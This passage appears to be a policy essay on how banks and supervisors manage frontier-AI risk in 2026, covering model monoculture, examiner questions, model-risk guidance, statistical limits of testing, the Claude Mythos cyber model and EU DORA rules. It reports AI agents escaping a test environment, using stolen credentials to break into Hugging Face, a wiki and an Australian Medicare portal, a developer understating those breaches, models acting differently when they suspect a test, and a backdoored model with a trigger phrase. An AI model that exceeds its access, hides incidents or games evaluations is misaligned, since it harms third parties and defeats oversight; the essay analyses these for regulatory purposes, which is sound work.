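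Suppose the twenty banks can either share a large developer's model, which has a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious fault each year, or each use a different small supplier's model, which has a 2 per cent chance. Sharing cuts the expected number of failures from 0.4 a year to 0.1 and makes each bank safer on its own, but all twenty now fail together about once in two hundred years. If each failure costs the same however many others happen at once, the large developer is clearly better. It becomes the worse choice only when a joint failure costs more than four times as much as twenty separate ones. A fault that left all twenty banks unable to make payments on the same day might well cost that much, but one that made their chatbots slightly worse would not.

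Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their simulated job market. Firms made the best hires when they used the newest models from different companies, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models. A rule that forced banks to use a wide variety of models could push some banks to use worse models.

Raghavan, who helped introduce the idea of monoculture, has since become less worried about it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that it is less of a problem than critics think, and doubt that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. Their argument concerns decisions about individuals, such as hiring and lending. It is less reassuring about payments or fraud checks, where the main worry is that many banks might fail on the same day.

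Defenders of large suppliers can add that banks are free to switch, which is a fair answer to the danger of a long outage if a bank has tested the replacement beforehand. An open-weight model is a possible fallback because a bank can run it on its own computers even if the developer goes offline. A small bank that gets its model inside a vendor's product has less freedom, since it usually cannot replace the model without replacing the product.

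Switching is a weaker answer to shared errors, because somebody has to discover the error first and the replacement may have it too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found, contrary to expectation, that a checking model from a different family did not share fewer errors with the model it was checking, though the experiment was small and used only a few open-weight models. Banks that all run the same open-weight model on their own computers would still share its mistakes, even though an outage at the developer could not affect them.

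Pooled records might one day show that fifteen of the twenty banks depend on one model for the same important task. A supervisor could then sensibly use its existing powers to require all fifteen to keep a tested fallback. It would have more trouble ordering any of them to give up the model, because each may have picked the safest product available and the supervisor would have no obvious way to decide which should switch. More thorough testing by the developer would help all fifteen at once, but the supervisor would again need authority over the developer to require it.

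## What a bank can learn about a frontier model it rents

A supervisor with no authority over a developer depends on what banks can find out. In 2026 American bank examiners began asking banks detailed questions about their AI. A bank can answer most questions about how it uses a model, but it knows much less about how the developer built it. The bank's own tests only partly make up for that.

### What examiners asked in 2026

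By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, identity checks on customers and sanctions screening. Three people familiar with the examinations described the questions in The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report. Examiners wanted to know:

- whether an AI tool can reach, or work out, data it has no permission to use
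- whether the bank can shut the tool off with a "kill switch", and who may decide to do so
- how the bank makes sure that vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards
- what the bank would do if the system failed, and how it would leave a vendor after a safety breach

One of the three said that AI now came up in every bank examination. The regulators were still gathering information and were not restricting particular uses.

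*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October examiners were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

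A bank using the FIS anti-money-laundering agent could answer many of these questions. It can find out which records the agent can open, decide who may switch it off, and work out how many investigators it would need the morning after doing so. To answer the question about subcontractors, the bank would have to ask FIS how it checks Anthropic and pass on the reply.

A bank may struggle to tell whether a product uses Chinese technology, because the vendor may have built it on an open-weight Chinese model without saying so. If the bank does find out, it learns where the developer is based but not whether the model is sound. A bank that runs such a model on its own computers need not send any data to China, but it still cannot check what went into the training.

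### The 2023 guidance on third parties

The questions about vendors rest largely on the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the three banking agencies issued jointly in June 2023. Under the guidance, a bank is as responsible for outsourced work as for its own. The guidance covers the relationship from planning to termination. The agencies proposed new third-party guidance in September 2026, but banks still use the 2023 text for now.

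A bank that obtained every contract clause the guidance suggests could audit the developer and the developer's relevant subcontractors. It would promptly learn of security breaches and receive an estimate of their effect on its customers. It could also end the contract without penalty if its federal regulator formally directed it to.

The developer would also acknowledge in writing that regulators may examine its work for the bank. This acknowledgment would make it awkward for the developer to argue later that the Bank Service Company Act did not apply, although a contract cannot give an agency powers that Congress has not granted.

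The guidance suggests that a supplier should tell the bank about significant changes, such as mergers, new subcontractors and the departure of key staff. This clause would need rewriting for AI because its examples don't include replacing the model, which could easily affect the bank's results more than a merger would.

The guidance also covers cases where a supplier won't allow visits or share what the bank asks for. The bank should then record what it could not find out, consider the risk this creates, and look for ways to address it, perhaps by using other information, adding its own controls or choosing another supplier. If it has little bargaining power, it should decide whether it can accept the risk that remains. It might also negotiate as part of a group of banks, within the limits of antitrust law.

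A bank can therefore follow the guidance carefully without learning what it set out to learn. Its file might record that the developer would not describe its training data, that the bank had arranged for staff to review the model's output, and that managers had accepted the remaining risk. This is probably the best a small bank can do. An examiner who reads the file will see that the bank is well run, but will know no more about the training data than the bank does.

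### What the 2026 guidance says about models

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011 when the three banking agencies issued it on 17 April 2026. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. A typical model is a program that estimates a borrower's chance of default.

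In a short section on models that a bank buys, SR 26-2 recognises that banks "may not receive from the vendor the underlying code, data, or methodology", but says that the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank or an outside party should validate the product by checking whether the model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, the data used to develop it and its performance, and then comparing its output with actual outcomes. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes these expectations as more streamlined than the old ones.

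None of this applies directly to a frontier model. In a footnote, the agencies call generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and state that "they are not within the scope of this guidance". The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover. So the bank must still have controls, but the agencies have not specified which ones.

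The FIS agent, which is built on Claude and investigates money laundering, falls into this gap. SR 26-2 also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model risk management applies to banks' anti-money-laundering systems, and the replacement guidance does not cover the agent.

The guidance is mild even where it applies. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act if poor management of a model amounts to an unsafe practice or breaks the law.

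### The dispute over leaving AI out

The main criticism comes from an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, which argues that regulators were wrong to remove the 2011 guidance without replacing it. The article accepts that the guidance suited an older kind of statistical model and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment.

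Under the old guidance, every model had a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Agents often work in a chain, each using the previous one's output, so it is harder to say who is responsible for the result. For example, if the FIS agent left a transfer out of its evidence, a second program that drafted the bank's report to the authorities would never receive it, and both programs might pass their separate tests.

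The OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies would ask for information about generative and agentic AI "in the near future". On 9 July, the consultancy CRA (2026) still described the request as planned.

In a letter on 23 October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). She warned that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI-enabled risks.

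Her targets probably included a rule on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem. According to criticism that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in February, the rule as first proposed would have let examiners act only if harm was likely and material. The agencies had adopted a final version by 22 September, when Compliance Alliance's *Bank Risk Management and Audit* listed a summary of it.

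A test of that kind would be hard to apply to AI. If an examiner finds that a bank does not know when its vendor last changed the underlying model, the examiner may be unable to show that a loss is likely, because nobody knows what the change did. Warren had also complained in a June letter to the Treasury Secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that the government had sharply cut the number of bank examiners while AI was making cyberattacks easier.

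Attorneys general from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress in a letter dated 23 September to regulate the developers themselves. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system".

State attorneys general wanted Congress to have federal experts oversee safety testing, and to have the government investigate AI incidents and publish its findings (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). They also wanted the states to keep their power to oversee the industry (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts these demands with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance.

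The agencies' restraint is defensible. The people who spoke to Reuters in June said AI was moving so much faster than rulemaking that formal guidance might be out of date by the time it appeared. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance because it left room for responsible innovation. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for guidance that can adapt, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). She also said regulators should assess whether the existing guidance was fit for the future.

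Banks also have duties even without a special rule. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must face the risks even if definitive guidance is impractical. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks examiners already have some tools.

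Language models change quickly, which is a good reason not to prescribe how a bank should validate them. It is a weaker reason not to require every bank to record the name and version of each model it depends on, since that requirement would stay useful as the models change. But the critics may expect too much of guidance addressed to banks. If SR 26-2 had fully covered frontier models, banks would have had to try to understand the data used to develop them, but developers could still have declined to provide it.

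### What a developer will tell a bank

Most frontier developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities and the safety tests the developer ran. The card is free and often long, and a small bank can read the same one as JPMorgan Chase. A bank can learn from it, for instance, that the model sometimes follows hidden instructions, and design its own checks for that. But the developer chooses which tests to run and what to publish, and is unlikely to have tested how well the model spots a shell company in a bank's own records.

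A bank can usually also get a security audit, typically a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, which is an independent auditor's assessment of a company's controls. The report is good evidence about matters such as who can open customers' data, but the auditor does not normally evaluate the model. An auditor could correctly find that a developer restricts access to its servers even if the model on those servers misreads one invoice in ten. Under the 2023 guidance, banks should consider whether a report's scope fits the work they are buying.

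The contract limits how much a bank can recover when something goes wrong. According to American Banker's article, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. On those terms, a bank that pays $500,000 a year and loses $20 million through a fault in the model could recover at most 2.5 per cent of its loss. A very large bank might negotiate a higher cap. A small bank that uses the FIS agent would have to claim against FIS, and whether FIS could then recover anything from Anthropic would depend on the contract between them.

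Developers commonly offer dated versions of a model, which customers can keep using until the developer retires them. A dated version is one of the most useful things a bank can ask for, because a test result means little if the model has changed since. The weights of a dated version should stay the same, but the developer may still change the filters and other software around them. A dated version also misses later improvements, and the developer will eventually retire it, so the bank needs enough notice to test the replacement. A bank that buys through a vendor also needs the vendor to agree not to switch versions early.

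The bank's own tests are probably its best evidence, because they use its own work. Before relying on the FIS agent, a bank could give it several thousand alerts that investigators at the bank have already resolved, and review every case where the agent and the investigators disagree. It could repeat the test whenever the model changed. A bank does not need the developer's secrets for this, and an examiner can check the results.

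### What the developer keeps to itself

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not normally give customers the weights of their frontier models. A bank instead sends requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The 2023 guidance suggests that a bank buying software consider an escrow agreement, under which a third party holds the source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer would be very reluctant to put its weights in escrow, since a thief who copied them would have the whole product.

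Having the weights would help a bank less than one might expect. The bank could keep the model running during an outage at the developer and be sure that nobody had changed it. But it could not read the weights like a program, and few banks employ anyone who could look inside a model for signs of tampering.

Without access to a frontier model's training data, a bank has more difficulty finding out why the model behaves as it does. If the bank's own credit model rejects too many self-employed applicants, its staff can check the loans used to build the model and perhaps find that few of them went to self-employed people. If a rented frontier model shows the same pattern, the staff can observe it but can't check the training data. They could report the pattern to the developer and wait for a response.

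A bank has even less claim to information about models the developer has not released, because it neither uses nor pays for them. If thieves stole such a model, or it escaped from a test, the bank could be harmed without having had a reason to ask about it.

Developers also have internal incidents. According to the attorneys general, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 16 July 2026. OpenAI acknowledged this within a week. In their letter, the attorneys general accuse the company of first describing the breach as the work of a few agents, before outside researchers found that more than 1,200 had been collaborating on more complex projects as early as May. They also say that OpenAI did not admit its agents had taken over a German wiki site until after news reports appeared.

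A bank that used OpenAI's models would probably have had no right to hear about any of this. The breach clause described in the 2023 guidance mainly covers intrusions that affect the bank and its customers, and the agents broke into somebody else's systems. Even under a broader clause, OpenAI could not have warned its customers until it realised its own technology was responsible. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and called the FBI before then, according to an earlier letter from 15 Republican attorneys general, also described by Connecticut Daily Intel.

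It is also hard to say what a bank should do with such a warning. Its own product might be working well. It could move to another developer, but the September letter says that Anthropic, Meta and at least one Chinese laboratory had since reported similar incidents. It could tighten its own limits on what agents may do, which would be sensible anyway, but only the developer could improve the test environment.

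### What a clean test result proves

A bank that cannot inspect how a developer made a model can at least test the model many times. Suppose it runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures. A simple calculation shows how high the model's failure rate could still be.

Let p be the share of cases on which the model fails. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

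(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in those tests would be less than 5 per cent. At a rate of one in 1,000, a bank that used the model 10 million times would see about 10,000 failures.

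| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

These are upper limits on the model's failure rate, and the model might never fail. Whether a limit is low enough depends on the job. Human investigators probably misjudge more than one laundering alert in 1,000, so a bank might be delighted with a model that misjudged at most one in 1,000. It would be less happy with an agent that sent one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account.

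Going from 3,000 tests to three million is mostly a problem of labour, because somebody has to know the right answer to each test. If an investigator needs ten minutes to settle a case, 3,000 cases take 500 hours, which a large bank can easily staff. Three million would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year.

Banks could lower this limit by combining their results. If twenty banks each ran 3,000 different tests on the same version of a model and none found a failure, together they would have 60,000 clean tests, and the limit would fall to one in 20,000. The 2023 guidance allows banks to share this kind of work, although each must still judge whether the results fit its own use. Shared testing is one advantage of many banks depending on one model, but it must be weighed against the risk that they all share the model's faults. A supervisor would be well placed to organise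 the testing.

### Why the true failure rate may be higher

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a bank has only 300 old cases and makes 3,000 tests by writing each case in ten different wordings. A model that handles the first wording will probably handle the other nine, so in the worst case the bank learns no more than it would from 300 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be one in 100.

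It also assumes that the bank recognises every failure it sees. The answers to the old cases come from investigators, who will have missed some laundering. A model that repeats their mistakes will get full marks. If the bank notices only half the failures, the limit doubles, from 10,000 to 20,000 failures in 10 million uses.

The model must also stay the same. When the developer releases a new version, the old results may still be a useful guide, but strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. A bank whose vendor switched models every month would need 500 hours of investigators' time each month to maintain the limit of one in 1,000. That is about three full-time staff, which a small credit union or community bank may be unable to spare.

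Real use can differ from the tests, particularly when criminals are involved. The tampered model in the earlier example treated any transfer as harmless if a rare phrase appeared in the payment record. Suppose the phrase appears by chance in one payment out of 10 million. A random sample of 3,000 payments would then have about a 0.03 per cent chance of including it, so the bank's test would almost certainly not reveal the tampering. But criminals who know the phrase can put it in every payment they make. The failure rate in real use then depends on how often they use the phrase, so the bank can't use its sample to set an upper limit on that rate.

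Finally, the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Frontier models sometimes write that a task may be a test, and a model might take more care when there are signs that its answers will be checked than it would in ordinary work.

A model's remark that it might be in a test does not prove that it behaved better because of that suspicion. The model is also probably less likely to suspect a test when it reviews old laundering alerts, which look much more like ordinary work than an invented scenario does. The problem is more serious for the examiners' October question about controlling autonomous systems. To find out whether an agent would exceed its authority, a bank has to stage a temptation, such as leaving a password where the agent can find it, and a capable model may well notice the staging.

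A bank can avoid part of this problem by checking real work. It could let the FIS agent handle live cases, then select 3,000 at random and have investigators review them without seeing the agent's conclusions. The agent could not tell which cases the bank would check, and the sample would match the bank's actual business at the time. The same 3/n limit would then apply to real use, though the check would still miss the rare phrase. The bank would also find mistakes only after they had happened, so this method is better suited to alerts that an investigator can reopen than to payments that nobody can recall.

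The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested some frontier models before their release, when banks could not yet rent them. The American position was less clear in June 2026. In a letter to the Treasury Secretary that month about AI agents in banks, Senator Mark Warner asked whether the Treasury itself had access to frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities, so that it could evaluate and test them (Warner, 2026).

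## Claude Mythos in 2026: a danger to banks that had not bought the model

A bank that rents a frontier model can test it and stop using it if the results are poor. Neither step protects the bank from attackers who use one. American regulators faced this problem in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company decided not to release it to the public.

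### From the Treasury meeting to the pause in examinations

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair weaknesses in important software before criminals had a comparable tool. The programme, called Project Glasswing, had 11 launch partners. Most were technology companies, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

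On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. They included the leaders of Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Regulators class all these banks as systemically important, meaning trouble at any of them could spread through the financial system.

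The officials told the executives to take the model seriously and run it against their own systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). They described no specific threat to banks. Within a week, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model. By mid-May, large American banks were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses it had flagged, according to The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks*.

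The Federal Reserve and the OCC then paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time for this work. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported the pause on 20 May and said the OCC was trying out Mythos itself. Dimon thought JPMorgan had hundreds of people working on the problem full time.

The pause was sensible if the engineers making the repairs would otherwise have been answering examiners' questions. People familiar with the decision said examiners were still dealing with the banks on security. But the regulators postponed some checks just when they believed the danger had grown, and it is unclear how many examinations they delayed or for how long.

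### Why this was not ordinary vendor risk

A criminal who gets hold of a model like Mythos could use it to find a weakness in the operating system on a community bank's computers, even if the bank uses no AI. The bank could have followed the 2023 guidance on third parties perfectly and still have no file on Anthropic, because it has no relationship with Anthropic to assess. If it did have a contract with Anthropic, cancelling that contract would deprive the bank of a defensive tool and would not hinder the criminal.

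The bank cannot act as one of Kraakman's gatekeepers either, because the criminal does not need anything that the bank could refuse to provide. The usual bargaining position was also reversed, since the banks wanted the model and Anthropic decided who could have it. Ordinary caution about vendors might even have misled a bank. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company was fighting in court, while the Treasury was urging banks to use its model.

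Bank supervisors could still make banks harder to attack, because a bank must protect its systems whoever the attacker is. But some weaknesses are outside a bank's control. In one test, Anthropic's researchers used a flaw in a web browser to let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The browser's maker has to repair that flaw and the bank's customers have to install the update, so an attacker could steal bank data even if the bank's own computers were secure.

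Only Anthropic could decide whether to release the model, what safeguards to add and how to control access to it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* mentions reports in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. Better vendor management at a bank would not have prevented that access.

The same article argues that no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back. The White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to delay a public release "until our officials have figured everything out". This suggests the government had some influence, but through direct talks with a willing company. In June, the government restricted two later Anthropic models for a few weeks, using export controls on the developer rather than any power over banks.

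### How large the jump in hacking ability was

Some cybersecurity specialists thought governments had overreacted. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that the early fears were beginning to look exaggerated.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combining about fifteen tests into one index. Most of the tests measured how well a model could exploit weaknesses rather than find them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had considered the two models about equal. Epoch AI explained that some of the published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was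 weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. The number of serious weaknesses recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, the organisations were probably also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of free software, used Mythos Preview and found one minor weakness. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools at finding weaknesses.

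*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports significant gains on simulated attacks that require many steps.

A bank should probably worry more about the improvement in exploiting weaknesses. Attackers can study a published patch to find the weakness it fixes, and a model that exploits weaknesses well leaves the bank less time to install the patch. Epoch AI concluded that organisations would have to patch their software much faster if such models became widely available.

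A lead of seven months also means that an ordinary model, improving at the earlier rate, would have caught up by about November 2026. Restricting Mythos could therefore only delay the spread of its abilities. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) was more pessimistic. He read a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from attackers.

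### What acting through the banks achieved

The regulators reached the largest banks very quickly because they already knew whom to call, and the banks had good reason to come. Power companies and hospitals run on much of the same software, but nobody appears to have summoned their chief executives that day.

The banks then found weaknesses in their own systems and began to repair them, and the OCC gained first-hand experience of the model. Many banks also worked directly with intelligence agencies to map the threats, Noonan and colleagues reported. It is hard to say how many of these gains the regulators caused, because JPMorgan had access to Mythos before the meeting and the other banks might have asked for it anyway. By June, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but the company did not say how many were in banks' systems.

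Banks also have to fix the flaws that are found. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, said in *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) that most institutions had nothing in place to handle so many findings and no one clearly responsible for how quickly they got fixed. An examiner can usefully press a bank on this without knowing anything about how Anthropic trained the model.

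Delay mattered because the head start was temporary. Suppose two banks each have 600 weaknesses and can repair 20 a week, so each needs 30 weeks. A bank that got the model in mid-April would finish in mid-November, shortly before the earliest date Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models. A bank that got it in mid-July would finish in mid-February. If rivals caught up on that earliest date, the second bank would still have about 200 weaknesses to repair.

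### Banks and supervisors without access

The Treasury invited only systemically important banks. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said in May that banks "of all sizes" had expressed concern about access to Mythos.

Access alone might not have helped a community bank much, because it writes little of its own software and cannot assign hundreds of people to repairs. It would probably gain more if its vendors had the model and sent it repaired products. On 2 June, Anthropic announced places in the programme for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were vendors whose software other organisations rely on. Broadridge, which supplies technology to much of the financial sector, joined that month. A bank whose vendor was not in the programme had no obvious way to get that vendor admitted.

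Foreign authorities could also warn their banks, but had more trouble getting them access to the model. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. In Britain, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England co-chairs with the trade body UK Finance, met on 22 April. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported the group's conclusion that the industry was "prepared".

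British banks could not yet use Claude Mythos on their own systems, and at the end of May the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that access had still not been worked out. On 15 May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had warned in a joint statement that frontier models already exceeded skilled human practitioners, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE, FCA and HMT joint statement on AI frontier models* (2026). They also told firms to consider automated defences and be ready to recover quickly from disruption, according to the FCA.

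Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief the Board's members on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). A supervisor could learn from such a briefing about weaknesses that its own banks had no means of finding. But Anthropic could have declined to give it, and the briefing would not enable the supervisor or its banks to search for other weaknesses.

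The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, was in the most awkward position. Frank Elderson, a senior ECB supervisor, said in May that euro area banks did not have Mythos and that this was "not an excuse for inaction". Later that month, after the ECB had questioned banks for weeks, its vice president, Luis de Guindos, said they were broadly not ready, according to CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*. Ara's *The ECB demands of European banks a plan to protect themselves* (2026) reported that in July the ECB gave the banks until 31 October to produce plans with specific measures.

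The ECB was right that a bank can do a lot to protect itself without Mythos, such as installing updates sooner, limiting what each employee can open and practising recovery. But ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that EU law lets the ECB demand repair plans and simulated attacks, but not supply the model. The ECB could require a bank to look for its weaknesses, but an American company decided whether the bank could use Mythos, the best tool for finding them.

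### A proposal for written procedures

The April meeting left no official record. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, argues that this put the banks in a difficult legal position. If one of them later suffered a cyberattack, shareholders might claim that its directors had ignored a warning, investors might say that its public statements had omitted a serious risk, and the FTC might call its security unreasonable given what its chief executive had heard. The bank would then have to rely on people's recollections to prove what the officials had said.

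The article proposes that the Treasury, the banking agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency issue joint guidance with four parts:

- the conditions that would justify a meeting, including a credible assessment that a model is far better at finding or exploiting weaknesses than earlier technology
- who must attend, covering at least the heads of systemically important financial institutions and major energy and healthcare organisations
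- a confidential written summary for the organisations that attended
- a duty on those organisations to give the summary to the board's risk committee and document their response

One objection to a written summary is that officials speak more freely without a record that a court might later demand. The article answers that the bankers left the meeting knowing they had received an important message, and that their lawyers would write their own versions anyway. That argument is persuasive for a meeting with five chief executives, whose lawyers could easily produce five different accounts. A summary would also give examiners something definite to check when they resumed their work.

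The procedure would have had a limited effect on 7 April. Its minimum list of institutions leaves out community banks and foreign supervisors, the groups that most lacked information. JPMorgan might not have received the summary either, because its chief executive was absent. The agencies could easily fix both problems by sending a version of the summary to every bank they supervise and to their foreign counterparts.

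The article also says that its framework would not alter any institution's obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth part. Guidance may not bind a bank the way a rule does, but a bank that must document its response has more work than before. The extra work may well be worthwhile, though the agencies should acknowledge that they are asking banks to do it.

A larger limitation is that the procedure starts only after the government learns about a dangerous model. In April, Anthropic had tested the model and briefed officials voluntarily. The proposal gives no agency new authority, so it would not require another developer to do the same.

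### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

OpenAI caused harm with a model that no customer was using. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, one of its agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

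The agent was researching medical spending and could not find the figures it was looking for, so it got into the portal without permission and retrieved non-public data. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agent was a test model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The company's models also accessed the websites of three other Australian public bodies without permission. OpenAI said the models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

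No regulated customer was involved. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the incidents happened "during internal training and evaluation". OpenAI both built and ran the model. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, was the victim. It could have secured its website better, but no check on a supplier would have revealed that OpenAI was running the agent. A bank supervisor could have examined every bank that used OpenAI's products without coming across the incident.

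The victims also depended on OpenAI to tell them what had happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of old training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September at an address meant for public tips, and the agency's staff noticed the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which was also affected, did not hear from OpenAI until 24 September, according to Stanciuc.

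Some facts were still unsettled even then. OpenAI said in its first email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed login credentials at the Medicare portal. Less than three weeks later, Stanciuc reported on the company's apology and wrote that the model had taken some credentials.

The Australian government responded by planning to regulate developers directly. On 10 November, it announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI will face no criminal penalty over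 the Medicare breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

A reporting duty would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of recording it, Services Australia would have heard almost four weeks sooner. But the company took nearly eight weeks to record the breach. To shorten that delay, a regulator would have to make the developer monitor its running agents more closely. Australia is considering such a duty, which would require AI companies to maintain security controls at every stage of development.

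## The European Union: designating critical suppliers and acting through their customers

Australia is still planning to regulate developers directly, while the European Union already has authorities that can inspect large technology companies, though only because banks and other financial firms depend on them. Their powers come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep working when its technology fails or is attacked.

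DORA combines indirect supervision with direct oversight. Every financial firm must manage the risks from its technology suppliers. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which are responsible for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets, also oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. If a critical supplier rejects their recommendations, the strongest measure available is to order its customers to stop using it.

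### What a bank must put in its contracts

DORA's rules on suppliers (reproduced with their official explanations in *Chapter V*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman) cover a broad range of information and communication technology services, including cloud computing, software and data analytics. Access to a frontier model almost certainly qualifies, so European supervisors avoid most of the American argument about whether a model is a service performed for a bank.

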